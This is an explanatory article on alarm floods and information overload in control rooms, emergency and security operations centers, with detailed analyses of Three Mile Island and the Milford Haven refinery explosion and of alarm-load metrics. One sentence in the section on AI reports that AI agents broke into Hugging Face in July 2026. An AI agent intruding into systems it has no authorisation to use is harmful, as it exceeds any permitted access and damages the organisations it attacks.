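# Information overload and alarm floods in crisis operations centers

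## What operations centers do and what overload means

An operations center is any room or team that receives signals about a developing event and directs the response. Examples include a refinery's control room, the office from which a county coordinates its response to a hurricane, and the team that watches a bank's computers for break-ins. Staff read the signals, check them, decide what to do, and pass instructions to whoever can act. Each step takes time, and in a crisis the signals can arrive faster than staff can get through them. Information overload occurs when more information arrives than people can use in the time available, so that adding more makes their decisions worse or later. The usual example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where alarms came in far faster than the operators could read them.

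### One signal through each kind of center

Control room operators run industrial processes, such as those in a refinery or power station, mostly from screens. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), a design guide for the controls of a particle accelerator, explains that operators need alarms because they can't watch every measurement at once. For example, a sensor in a storage tank measures the level and sends it to the control system, which compares it with a threshold that an engineer chose in advance. If the tank fills too fast and the level reaches the threshold, a horn sounds and a line flashes on the operator's screen. The operator presses a button to acknowledge the alarm, which silences the horn but doesn't stop the tank from filling. In the test plant of *OperAItor* (2026), a framework in which AI agents operate a chemical process, a fault that keeps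 getting worse after the alarm can set off an automatic protective trip and then a plant stop, whether or not anyone has acknowledged the alarm.

Most of the time spent on an alarm comes after the operator presses the button. *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (IEC, 2022), the international standard on the subject, divides the operator's work into detecting, diagnosing and responding. For the tank alarm, the operator has to find out why the tank is filling, close a valve, and watch until the level starts to fall. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guidance document from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, allows an average of ten minutes for the whole cycle. An operator handling alarms one at a time can therefore deal with about six an hour.

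Some alarms go to people outside the operations room, sometimes to a single phone. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes such a system at a physics laboratory in Illinois. When the control logic raises an alarm, an automatic dialer texts the one person who holds the coordinator's phone and emails a short list of experts. Critical alarms go out at any hour and also reach the laboratory's dispatch office, which has a ranked list of experts to call. Non-critical alarms raised at night are held until business hours.

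An emergency operations center is where a government or organization coordinates its response to a disaster. Its staff work mostly from reports by people. The *Emergency Operations Center How-to Quick Reference Guide* (2022), which the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wrote for local and state governments, lists four functions: collecting, analyzing and sharing information; supporting requests for resources; coordinating plans; and in some cases giving policy direction. Suppose a resident phones to say that water is running over a bridge. A call-taker types up the call, a dispatcher sends a crew, and an entry goes into the center's incident log, next to status reports and damage assessments from other agencies. An analyst has to work out which bridge the caller meant and whether a call from an hour earlier was about the same one. Analysts then summarize the information in reports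 for the officials in charge, who close the road and change the evacuation route. Someone also orders barriers and tracks their delivery.

An operations center falls behind when reports arrive faster than its analysts can process them. If reading, checking and logging a report takes four minutes, three analysts can clear 45 an hour. If 60 an hour arrive, the backlog grows by 15 every hour. Even if the analysts keep up this pace, a report that arrives after four hours joins a queue of 60 and waits 80 minutes before anyone opens it.

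A security operations center is the team that watches an organization's computer systems for attacks. For example, a program on an employee's laptop might record an odd login. A central system collects such records from the whole organization, compares them with its detection rules, and issues a signal called an alert when a rule matches. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers of analysts. The first tier sorts alerts, the second investigates those that look serious, and the third searches for hidden intruders and reconstructs attacks afterwards. The response may be as simple as cutting the laptop off from the network.

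Handling times are better documented in security operations centers than in emergency management. In the center that *SherAgent* (2026) examined, thousands of raw alerts arrived each day, and analysts still had to handle hundreds of high-priority ones after automatic filtering. They spent 10 to 20 minutes on each high-severity alert. At 15 minutes each, 300 alerts would take 75 hours, or more than nine eight-hour shifts. In a sample of 596 alerts, over half had never occurred before, so the analysts had no earlier case to go by. Alert volumes vary widely between centers. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security work, finds no standard benchmark. It cites a median of roughly 100 alerts a day per organization and close to 1,000 in the largest, along with other reports of well over ten thousand. Some of that variation is probably due to whether alerts are counted before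 or after filtering, since the first number can be many times the second.

An operations center can process signals only as fast as its slowest step. In all three centers, that step is usually a person reading, checking and deciding, so faster sensors or telephone systems only lengthen that person's queue.

### Alarms and alarm floods

Three bodies write the documents that industrial plants take their definitions from. The International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional society, publishes the standard ISA-18.2, which it first issued in 2009, updated in 2016 and planned to start on the next version of in 2023. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 62682. It adapted the first edition from the 2009 ISA text and added changes from the 2016 text to the second, published in 2022. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) publishes a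 guide called EEMUA 191. According to EEMUA, users of alarm systems developed the guide with input from the British safety regulator and first published it in 1999. The fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), uses terms aligned with those of the latest standards, according to a trade magazine article, PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024). The documents draw so heavily on one another that a number found in all three is a shared convention and should not count as three separate findings.

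In this tradition, an alarm is a signal that something is wrong and that the operator must respond in time. exida's *Alarm Management*, a consultancy's commentary on the ISA and IEC wording, explains that this definition excludes limits that only write to a log, messages meant for a maintenance technician, and notices of normal conditions such as a closed valve. Plants often break the definition by using alarms to make operators "aware" of things, a practice that ISA Interchange, the society's blog, attributes to the mistaken belief that the control system has no other way to reach them. EEMUA 191 treats alerts, events and prompts as separate from alarms for this reason, so its "alert" differs from a security analyst's.

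A nuisance alarm is one that calls for no action. Some duplicate another alarm. Others chatter, meaning they switch on and off repeatedly because a measurement fluctuates around its threshold. The standard fix for chattering is a gap between the value that starts an alarm and the value that ends it. With a threshold *L* and a gap *h*, a high alarm starts when the measured value reaches *L* and clears only when the value drops below *L* − *h*. If the tank's alarm starts at 80% full and the gap is 2%, a level drifting between 79% and 81% raises one alarm instead of the dozens it might raise without the gap. Alarms also accumulate because adding one seems prudent whenever someone notices a new way for the plant to fail. EEMUA warns that they can accumulate until their volume in bad conditions becomes a cause of failures.

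An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. The IChemE Safety Centre, drawing on ISA-18.2 (2016) and the third edition of EEMUA 191, gives the usual thresholds. A flood begins when, for example, more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, and it ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. If an operator receives 4, 13, 8, 6 and 3 alarms in successive ten-minute periods, the flood begins in the second period, continues through the third and fourth, and ends in the fifth. A steady eight alarms per period would not count as a flood if the rate had never passed ten. Like the gap between the points at which a single alarm turns on and off, the separate thresholds keep a rate that hovers around ten from registering as a series of short floods.

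The flood threshold is useful for counting floods, but a crew can fall behind well below it, which is why performance targets for ordinary running are much lower. Ten alarms in ten minutes leave one minute for each, but under the same guidance an operator is expected to need ten. Part of that time is spent waiting for the process to respond, so an operator can work on several alarms at once. The guidance's benchmarks apply only to process plants with a centralized control room, and other industries need to work out their own.

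An alarm flood is defined by the number of alarms, whereas overload is a state of the operators. ISA's *From Managing to Optimizing Alarms* describes how a flood leads to overload because operators can no longer pick out the important alarms from the duplicate or irrelevant ones. But twelve alarms that all follow from one failed pump may be easy for an experienced operator to handle, and an emergency operations center can be overloaded on a day when no alarm sounds.

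### Fatigue takes months

Alarm fatigue is the habit of ignoring alarms, which people learn over weeks or months because most of the alarms have meant nothing. An alarm flood, by contrast, can overwhelm an operator on the first day in the job. The IChemE Safety Centre attributes fatigue to poor alarm rates while the plant is stable, which cause operators to stop believing the alarms and start ignoring them.

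Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large security operations environment in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in ten thousand, were linked to a true attack. An analyst who received 40 unsorted alerts a shift would see one that mattered every 250 shifts on average, or about once per working year. To cope, analysts skim by severity score or write blanket rules that hide whole classes of alert, which leaves blind spots that a skilled attacker can exploit.

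Ndichu and colleagues use "alert fatigue" more broadly, to mean that any of three quantities has passed a site's limit: the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, the share on which nobody makes a decision, or the loss of accuracy during a shift. The last two can happen in a single bad night, so this definition combines fatigue with plain overload. The narrower meaning is more practical for anyone who runs a center, because extra staff may help a crew cope with a bad night but will not restore trust in alarms that have been wrong for a year.

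### Alarms and reports

An alarm has a fixed threshold and a known source. Someone decided in advance which measurement would trigger it and, if the plant did the work properly, what the operator should do. Sensors can fail and cause false alarms, but an operator who doubts a level reading knows which instrument produced it and can often check a second one. A report, by contrast, is free text. Its writer chose what to mention and may have been frightened, far away or passing on what someone else said. The report can be wrong, late or repeated, and the operator can't tell which from its form.

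A chattering alarm adds no information the twentieth time it sounds, but repeated public reports can. When three residents who do not know each other report water over the same bridge, the second and third calls make the first more credible, and a center that discards them as duplicates loses evidence. Staff can also easily mistake one flooded bridge for three, or two bridges for one. According to FEMA's guide, data gathered online from many volunteers is in many cases more accurate, and faster to obtain, than data from traditional sources. The guide gives no figures to support this, but the claim is a fair warning against treating a large volume of public reports as noise.

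Reports are also harder to count than alarms. Ten alarms are ten short lines on a screen, but ten reports may be ten sentences or two hundred pages, so an emergency operations center cannot use the ten-in-ten-minutes rule unchanged. Security alerts fall between alarms and reports. A rule triggers them, as with alarms, but so few come from real attacks that an analyst must investigate each one, much as they would a rumor.

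### The question that AI raises

A fast AI crisis is an emergency that AI systems cause or drive and that changes within minutes or hours, so the information officials act on may be out of date before staff finish assembling it. In a small example from July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In a larger case, security alerts would arrive as fast as software could generate them, while reports would come from people who did not yet understand what they were seeing. AI is also an obvious tool for coping with both. Ndichu and colleagues list among its uses learning which alerts have been false in the past, summarizing incidents and drafting response plans. But someone has to read and check each summary. The tool reduces the workload if this takes less time than reading the original messages would have, and adds to it if this takes more time or if the tool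 keeps producing analysis that nobody needs. It is unclear which would happen in the first hours of a fast AI crisis.

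## Telling from an accident record whether too many signals did the harm

Much of the evidence that too many signals make decisions worse comes from accidents. This evidence is hard to interpret because a serious accident nearly always sets off a great many alarms, whether or not they affect anyone's judgment. Several things go wrong at once, and each trips its own alarms. If an investigator finds 200 alarms and a bad decision in the same ten minutes, one broken pump may have caused both. To blame the alarms, the investigator has to show that the crew would have decided better with fewer of them.

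### A test of three questions

The test starts from the decisive signal, meaning the one that would have prevented most of the harm if the crew had acted on it correctly. It asks:

1. Did the equipment show the signal to the crew?
2. Did anyone notice it while there was still time to act?
3. Would the crew have acted rightly if this signal had stood alone?

The number of signals is a likely cause only if the relevant signal appeared, the operator didn't notice it in time, and the operator knew how to respond to it. Suppose a storage tank overflows while forty other alarms are sounding. If the level sensor stuck at 70%, the tank alarm never came up, and the plant needed a better sensor. If the operator saw the alarm and took it for the usual false reading, the other forty did not hide it. If the operator had never learned which valve to close, the tank would have overflowed even without the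 other alarms. The other forty are the best explanation if the tank alarm came up, the operator found it only after the spill, and the same operator had dealt correctly with the same alarm a week earlier.

Each question needs different evidence. Instrument recordings can establish whether a signal appeared. Whether anyone noticed it is harder to establish, since operators often acknowledge alarms just to stop the noise, so a recorded button press doesn't prove that anyone noticed the signal. Testimony helps, though witnesses give it after learning how the accident ended. An investigator can only infer what the crew would have done if the signal had appeared alone, based on their training and procedures and on what they or others did when the same signal came up on another day.

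That last comparison is easier at plants that follow *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Under its principles, every alarm should have a defined response, and operators should have enough time to carry it out before the plant's condition gets worse. If nobody defined the response, an investigator has no standard for judging what the crew did.

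The test works for reports as well as alarms. A report counts as shown when it reaches the emergency operations center, and as noticed when someone opens it and understands it. The center's incident log may record both times. For example, a report of water over a bridge might arrive at 2:00, but an analyst might not open it until 3:20, after the bridge has collapsed. If the center promptly closed other roads that night after similar reports, the backlog probably did the harm.

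Even if the answers are yes, no and yes, other explanations remain possible. An operator can miss a light because it is on the back of a panel, because something covers it, or because of alarm fatigue. The test also considers only one signal at a time, but sometimes no single signal is decisive and the crew has to combine several. Both difficulties arise in the Three Mile Island accident.

### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

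The accident happened at the second of two reactors on Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. In a reactor of this type, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators. There it boils a separate supply of water, called feedwater, into steam that drives the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, part water and part steam, keeps the pressure steady. The crew used the tank's water level to judge how much water the reactor held. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opens if the pressure climbs too high.

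The feedwater pumps stopped at 36 seconds past four in the morning, with the reactor at 97% power. The turbine shut down, the pressure rose, the relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down eight seconds after the first pump stopped, all of which was normal. Radioactive decay in the core still produced about 6% of the earlier heat, enough to damage the fuel unless water kept carrying the heat away. The pressure then dropped, and the relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open and reactor water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

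A light on their panel led the operators to believe the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the official inquiry, explained that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. Nothing on the panel showed the valve's actual position.

Four men handled the first phase: the shift supervisor, William Zewe; the foreman, Fred Scheimann; and two control room operators, Edward Frederick and Craig Faust. They had a second problem from the start. Emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically, and an operator saw that they were running, but a closed valve on each of the two supply lines blocked the water. Two lights showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes. Eight minutes into the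 accident, someone discovered the closed valves, and Faust opened them.

By then the crew had made the mistake that ruined the reactor. Two minutes into the accident, the emergency cooling system had begun pumping about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. The water level in the pressurizer was already climbing, and the operators had learned in training never to let the system fill completely, or "go solid", because the pressure then becomes hard to control. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, Frederick shut one down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. A minute later the water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed water out of the core and into the pressurizer, raising the level there further. The crew concluded that the reactor still had too much water and began to drain it.

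Meanwhile more than 100 of the control room's some 1,500 alarms had come on almost together. A single button acknowledged all of them, so an operator who pressed it to stop the noise also acknowledged alarms that nobody had read. Lights for elevator trouble sat among the alarms for a loss of coolant. The crew was also used to seeing alarms lit, because the panel had never had fewer than 52 lit before the accident. Faust later testified, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," and said it was giving the crew no useful information.

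Useful information did reach the crew, from the panel and from elsewhere. These were the main signs, over the first two hours, that the reactor was losing water or that the water in it was boiling:

| Sign | When | What the crew made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure fell while the pressurizer level rose | From the first minute | Trusted the level and cut back the cooling water |
| The drain pipe behind the relief valve ran hot, up to 285°F | First two hours | Put the heat down to a known small leak and to the valve's brief opening |
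| Water rose in the sump, the lowest point of the reactor building | Alarm at 4:11 | Confirmed the reading, could not tell where the water came from, and stopped the sump pumps |
| Instruments counted more neutrons in the core than normal | 4:20 | Did not recognize it as a sign of steam |
| The main coolant pumps shook violently | Shortly after 5:00 | Feared damage and switched all four off by 5:41 |

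The drain pipe temperature shows how a useful reading can stop serving as a warning long before an accident. One emergency procedure treated 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve, and another told operators to close the backup valve at 130°F. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and Zewe remembered readings of about 198°F, and occasionally just over 200°F, during normal operation, with no ill effect. On the morning of the accident, he saw a reading he recalled as about 230°F and thought the pipe was still cooling down.

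The operators closed the backup valve at 6:22, which stopped the leak. By then the top of the core was already out of the water, and for reasons nobody has explained, the crew waited almost another hour before turning the emergency cooling pumps back up. The President's Commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on around 90% of the fuel rods.

### The dispute over the alarms

The President's Commission faulted the alarms because operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones or pick out the important ones. The engineering firm Burns and Roe had recognized the danger of too many alarms while designing the plant but never resolved it. A control room operator had complained to his superiors after an incident in April 1978, but the utility had changed nothing. Yet the Commission's staff, in a separate study of the control room, concluded that no malfunction there was crucial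 and that the information the operators needed was available.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Equipment malfunctions when it fails to work as designed, and a panel that lights 100 alarms because 100 limits have been passed is working as designed. The Commission was criticizing the design itself. Information can also be "available" but hard to use. Some of the key indicators were on the back of the control panel, where someone had to walk around to see them, and several instruments had gone off scale. Even so, the staff had a point, because the crew had read much of the information and misunderstood it.

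The investigators established this much partly through luck. The alarm printer fell behind and at one point jammed, losing part of its record. But Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, had installed a temporary data recorder when the plant started up and had never removed it. Federal rules did not require one. Without it, the investigators would have had far less evidence to check the operators' memories against, and might never have settled the first two questions of the test.

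On the evidence they did have, the test only weakly supports the view that the alarms caused the core damage. The relief valve light fails on the first question, because no display showed the valve's true position and a quieter panel would have had the same misleading light. The drain pipe temperature, the sump level and the odd combination of pressure and level all fail on the second, because people noticed them while there was still time to act. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and was as puzzled as the crew. He had never seen the pressurizer level so high while the pressure was low.

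An earlier incident suggests that the crew at Three Mile Island would have misread the rising pressurizer level even in a quiet control room. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. There too the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. Nothing serious followed, because the plant was running at only 9% power and closing the backup valve after about 20 minutes stopped the leak. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core, and he urged the company to send operators clear instructions. The company had still sent none when the Three Mile Island accident began thirteen months later. The Davis-Besse crew may also have faced a crowd of alarms, so the comparison is imperfect. But since crews at two plants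 misread the same gauge in the same way, the mistake seems to have come more from what operators had learned about the gauge than from one plant's alarm panel.

In its overview, the President's Commission listed the causes in a similar order, with training first, confusing procedures second, the failure to pass on lessons from earlier accidents third, and the control room fourth. The Commission found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the relief valve stuck open, if the crew had left the emergency cooling alone, but it made no such claim for better alarms. Some members wanted control rooms modernized completely, and all agreed that a few fairly cheap improvements would have made the accident significantly easier to manage.

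Other investigations had blamed the accident on operator error. The Commission accepted that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious one, but did not think this explained why trained people had acted as they did. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, covered eight investigations and found that most attributed the accident to a combination of equipment failures, poor training, poor design and inadequate procedures. Their agreement adds some confidence, but less than eight independent results would, because every investigator had to rely on much the same records and witnesses.

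The interruptions the alarms caused are a better argument for blaming them than their number. No instrument in the control room showed directly that the reactor's water was boiling. An operator had to work that out from the temperature and pressure readings together. Constant interruption could easily spoil this kind of reasoning, even for an operator who notices every reading. The three-question test can miss this effect because it evaluates each signal separately.

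The way the leak ended gives this argument some support. Leland Rogers, the local representative of Babcock & Wilcox, was away from the alarms when he asked during a conference call at about six o'clock whether the backup valve was shut. In one account, Frederick said the suggestion to close it came from a supervisor arriving for the next shift, who also had not spent the previous two hours in front of the panel. But Frederick also testified that he and his colleagues closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to do, and nobody has settled which version is right. Newcomers did not always help, since Kunder had been in the control room for more than an hour and a half before anyone closed the valve. Newcomers can also correct a crew that has settled on a wrong diagnosis, which can happen even when no alarms are sounding.

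The closed emergency feedwater valves come closest to passing the test. At least one of the two lights was in plain view, nobody noticed it for several minutes, and Faust did the right thing as soon as he found the valves closed. The alarms may well have kept the crew from looking sooner. But the operator first overlooked the lights 14 seconds into the accident, when there had been almost no time for anything to wear him down, and the eight minutes without feedwater made no significant difference to the outcome. At most, the delay added to the confusion while the crew was trying to understand the main problem.

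Faust's complaint about the panel is weaker evidence of overload than it appears. He objected that the alarms gave him no useful information, and ten irrelevant alarms could have been just as useless to him as a hundred. The 52 alarms that were always lit suggest that the panel had been growing less useful for a long time, which is closer to alarm fatigue than to the effect of a flood.

### The Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

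The explosion at the refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, followed about five hours of trouble. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a severe electrical storm disturbed several parts of the plant on a Sunday morning. Lightning started a fire, which forced the shutdown of the unit that distilled crude oil and fed the others. In the part of the site where the explosion later happened, operators shut down every unit during the morning except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as gasoline. They tried to keep it running when they should have shut it down.

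A valve at the outlet of one vessel was closed, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept pushing flammable liquid into the vessel until it was full. The liquid could then escape only through the pressure relief system and into the line to the flare, the burner that disposes of unwanted gas. A drum on that line catches any liquid, but the flare system could not handle this much. Liquid broke through the drum, the drum's outlet pipe failed, and about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapor escaped. The cloud reached an ignition source about 110 meters away and exploded. The explosion also disabled the flare system, so the safest course was to let the fires burn, and they did not go out until Tuesday evening.

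In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or about one every two seconds. The alarm system ranked 87% of alarms as high priority, so the ranking barely helped them decide what to read first. If the same share held in those final minutes, operators who read only the high-priority alarms would still have had about 240 to read.

The screens made the alarms harder to interpret. None gave an overview of the process, so the operators would have had to compare readings from different screens, while new alarms kept arriving, to see that liquid was entering a vessel and not leaving it. Meanwhile, managers had taken up operating work instead of considering the plant as a whole.

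The most important alarm had come earlier, at 12:56, about 25 minutes before the explosion. It was for the flare drum, and no one is known to have seen it.

This alarm fits the pattern of yes, no and yes better than anything at Three Mile Island. The equipment showed it, and apparently nobody noticed it in time. Its meaning was also much plainer than that of a rising pressurizer level. Liquid was collecting in a drum meant to keep liquid out of the flare, and someone needed to find the source and stop the flow. IChemE Safety Centre guidance allows an operator ten minutes on average to deal with an alarm, and these operators had more than twice that.

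It is unclear whether they would have shut the cracker down. They and their managers had been trying to keep it going since the morning, and they might have looked for a way to empty the drum and carry on. Even that would probably have made someone ask why the drum was filling. It is reasonable to think that the alarm, on its own, would have led to a better decision, but no one can prove that from the accident.

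The count of 275 alarms covers only the last 10.7 minutes, and the flare drum alarm came up at 12:56, about a quarter of an hour before that period began. The count therefore can't show how busy the operators were when that alarm came up. They were probably busy then too, since they had been dealing with a disturbed plant for hours, and the later burst would have made the alarm harder to find for anyone who went back to look. But the 275 alarms can't be the reason the operators first missed it, because they came afterwards.

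HSE concluded that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also listed poor maintenance of plant and instruments, and a plant modification made without assessing its possible consequences. Fewer alarms could have improved the chance that someone would understand what was happening in the last 25 minutes and stop the pumps, but they would not have changed the maintenance or the modification, or opened the closed valve.

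Two people could not keep up, so the managers' decision to help with operating work is understandable. But a manager who works through alarms has no time to ask what they have in common, and since the screens gave no overview, someone had to stand back to get one. At Three Mile Island the station manager, Gary Miller, arrived soon after seven o'clock and put one man in charge of the operators and others in charge of radiation, procedures, technical support and maintenance. That left him free to direct the response as a whole. This doesn't prove that his approach works, because the core was already badly damaged by then, and the President's Commission found long delays before anyone fully recognized the damage, even after senior staff had taken charge.

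### How far the two accidents support the claim

Milford Haven is better evidence than the more famous Three Mile Island that a large number of signals can make judgment worse. At the Milford Haven refinery, operators missed a plain warning during a long disturbance, and the regulator concluded that the alarms had weakened the response. At Three Mile Island, the crew saw several of the important signs but explained them wrongly, a mistake operators elsewhere had already made. The alarms there probably made a hard problem harder, but it would take a much stronger argument to show that the crew would have saved the core if there had been fewer of them.

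Both cases are less conclusive than an experiment. In each, a valve was in one position while the control room indicated the other, so the operators started from a false belief. A crew in that situation may search the alarms for the wrong thing, and nobody can tell from these two accidents how much of the difficulty came from the false belief and how much from the number of alarms.

They are also a biased sample. Investigators write long reports about alarm floods that end in explosions or melted fuel, but seldom about floods that a crew handled without harm. If crews cope with most floods, we can learn little from two famous failures about how often a flood leads to a bad decision. An operations center can correct part of this bias by applying the test to its own near misses and to busy shifts that ended well. It can also ask how crews under heavy load found the important signal in time.

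## Measuring the load against what a crew can handle

An operations center has to know how busy each shift was before it can compare its bad shifts with the busy ones that ended well. Process plants have had published targets for alarm load since 1999, when EEMUA issued its guide. They use four measures: the average alarm rate, the highest count in any ten minutes, the share of time in flood, and the number of alarms left standing. Plants should count alarms separately for each operator's console, because a site-wide total doesn't show how many alarms each operator had to read.

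### Four measures and their targets

*Alarm Management By the Numbers* (VanCamp, 2016) lists the targets that plants usually copy from the EEMUA, ISA and IEC documents. It also gives examples of action limits, the values at which a plant should look for a cause and fix it, though sites often set these themselves. VanCamp markets alarm products for the control-system maker Emerson. The IChemE Safety Centre similarly distinguishes "sub-optimal" from "poor" performance.

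| Measure, per operator | Usual target | Action limit in VanCamp's example | "Poor" for the IChemE Safety Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average new alarms in ten minutes | 1 to 2 | More than 3 | More than 2 |
| Highest count in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 10 | More than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | Over 5% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms standing for more than 24 hours | Fewer than 5 | More than 5 | More than 20 |

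The average alarm rate is the easiest measure to calculate, but it is also the easiest to misread because it hides bursts. In an example from VanCamp, a system averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, above the target of 12 but below the action limit of 18. A manager who saw only the average might not have acted. The rate was 100.7 an hour during floods and 7.9 outside them. These figures imply that floods took up about 9% of the time but accounted for more than half of the alarms.

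A plant can meet the target of less than 1% of time in flood and still have one terrible day. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so a plant can spend seven of them in flood and stay under 1%. The entire five-hour disturbance at Milford Haven would have been about 0.7% of a month, within the target, but the highest ten-minute alarm count would have revealed it.

Plants also count flood time in two ways. Under the EEMUA rule, a flood continues until a ten-minute period brings fewer than five alarms, but VanCamp considers it equally acceptable to count only the periods with more than ten alarms. If successive periods bring 4, 13, 8, 6 and 3 alarms, the EEMUA rule gives 30 minutes of flood and the simpler count gives 10 minutes. Flood times from two sites are therefore comparable only if both use the same method.

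Alarms that stand for more than a day, which engineers call stale, are hard to count because the log records when an alarm starts and ends but not when it turns 24 hours old. A report on one week can therefore miss an alarm that started the week before or was still lit at the end. Sampling the live alarm list at regular intervals avoids this. Operators can also hide a stale alarm, which lowers the count without fixing the fault, so a reviewer also needs the list of hidden alarms. If most of the 52 or more alarms that were always lit at Three Mile Island were the same from one day to the next, the plant had about ten times as many stale alarms as the present target.

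Plants meet the target for the average far more often than the target for the peak. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, collected one to three months of records from each of 37 consoles at refining and petrochemical companies in the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry research group. The median console received 1.77 alarms per ten minutes, and about a third of the consoles averaged less than one. None kept every ten-minute period within ten alarms, and only two came close. Twenty-four had at least one period with more than 100 alarms, a level at which EEMUA expects operators to abandon the alarm system. The companies admitted that their better consoles were overrepresented, so the industry was probably doing worse overall.

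These records are about twenty years old, but they help offset the bias in accident reports. If nearly two thirds of fairly good consoles had such a flood within three months, then enormous floods were common and very few ended in an explosion. An operations center probably has several such floods in its own records to learn from.

### The backlog rule

To calculate how far behind a crew has fallen, which none of the four measures shows, a center needs the number of signals that arrive per minute, *a*, and the number the crew can handle per minute, *h*. When *a* is larger than *h*, the queue grows by *a* − *h* signals every minute, so after *t* minutes it holds (*a* − *h*) × *t* signals. A new signal that has to wait its turn will then wait (*a* − *h*) × *t* / *h* minutes.

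Suppose an operator can handle one alarm a minute, and three arrive every minute for ten minutes. The operator handles ten of the 30 in that time, leaving 20, so the last to arrive waits 20 minutes. If the rate then falls to four alarms every ten minutes, the flood is officially over, but the queue shrinks by only 0.6 alarms a minute and takes another 33 minutes to clear. The operator is overloaded for more than 40 minutes in total, most of which a report on flood time would count as normal running.

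The rule simplifies by assuming that people take signals in order of arrival, whereas a good operator looks for the urgent ones and lets the others wait longer. It also treats *h* as fixed, although people may slow down as the load rises. Because signals tend to come in clumps, short queues form even when the average arrival rate is a little below *h*. A center that plans to keep its staff busy every minute will therefore often be behind.

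The rule is still useful where no alarm standard applies. An emergency operations center can find both rates in its incident log if the log records when each report arrived and when someone opened it. The age of the oldest unopened report is an even simpler measure, which staff can look up in seconds during a crisis, and it shows how out of date the center's picture may be. If analysts in a security operations center need 15 minutes for each serious alert, *h* is four an hour per analyst, so a limit of ten alerts in ten minutes would be far too high for one person.

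### The alarm printer at Three Mile Island

The printer in the control room at Three Mile Island is a good test of the rule because its handling rate really was fixed. It printed one alarm every 4.2 seconds, or about 14 a minute, and could store 1,365 alarms waiting to print. A burst of 100 alarms would take seven minutes to print. If the store was full, the last alarm in it would wait almost 96 minutes to print. An alarm that took the last place at 5:00 would have printed at about 6:36, after the crew had closed the valve that stopped the leak.

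The longest recorded lag was at least 161 minutes, but a full store accounts for only 96. The printer's 73-minute paper jam may explain the difference, because a stoppage delays every alarm in the store by its full length. A full store and the jam would together produce a lag of 169 minutes, so a nearly full store and the jam could have produced the recorded lag. This arithmetic doesn't establish how many alarms were in the store when the paper jammed.

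NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, gives a different account of what happened to the record. It says an operator dumped the stored alarms to clear an hour-long backlog at the printer, which destroyed most of the data for about 90 minutes of the accident. An hour's backlog would have been about 860 alarms. If this is right, the operator gave up the record to get current information, which was reasonable while trying to run a reactor but made it harder to work out the order of events later. The crew still had the panel lights, so the printer delay didn't leave them without alarms.

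### Thirteen alarms a minute at Milford Haven

At Milford Haven, 275 alarms came in the last 10.7 minutes, about 26 a minute. If the two operators split them evenly, each had about 13 a minute to read, against a flood threshold of one a minute. If each tried to read all of them, each had about 26.

This load was equivalent to about 257 alarms in ten minutes. VanCamp describes peaks above 250 as common where alarm systems perform poorly, and says they would overwhelm even the most skilled operator.

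### Where ten in ten minutes comes from

According to VanCamp, who sits on the ISA committee, the committees behind the three documents based their targets largely on the practical experience of participating companies. He calls for more research into what operators can actually do. When he wrote in 2016, researchers had already studied this by timing operators as they dealt with plant upsets and by giving people alarms at different rates to see when their performance dropped.

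Reising, Downs and Bayn took the first approach in 2004, in work that Reising and Montgomery later summarized. They filmed operators responding to upsets on a realistic training simulator and measured how often each type of response occurred and how long it took. From this they estimated that an operator needs about 49 seconds for an average alarm. Earlier research on mental workload suggested that a task should fill no more than 80% of a person's available time. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives 61 seconds, or about one alarm a minute, almost exactly the threshold EEMUA had already published.

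The match is impressive but not conclusive, because the result depends on the 80% allowance as well as the observed times. An allowance of 60% would have given about seven alarms in ten minutes. The calculation also estimates capacity for only one generation of alarm displays, and it can't show how well a crew performs at nine, eleven or twenty alarms.

The 49 seconds are consistent with the ten minutes that the IChemE Safety Centre allows for each alarm, since the operator spends much of that time waiting. But an operator who receives one alarm a minute and takes ten minutes to finish each will have ten unfinished alarms to track at any moment. At the normal operating target of about one alarm every ten minutes, the same operator would have only one.

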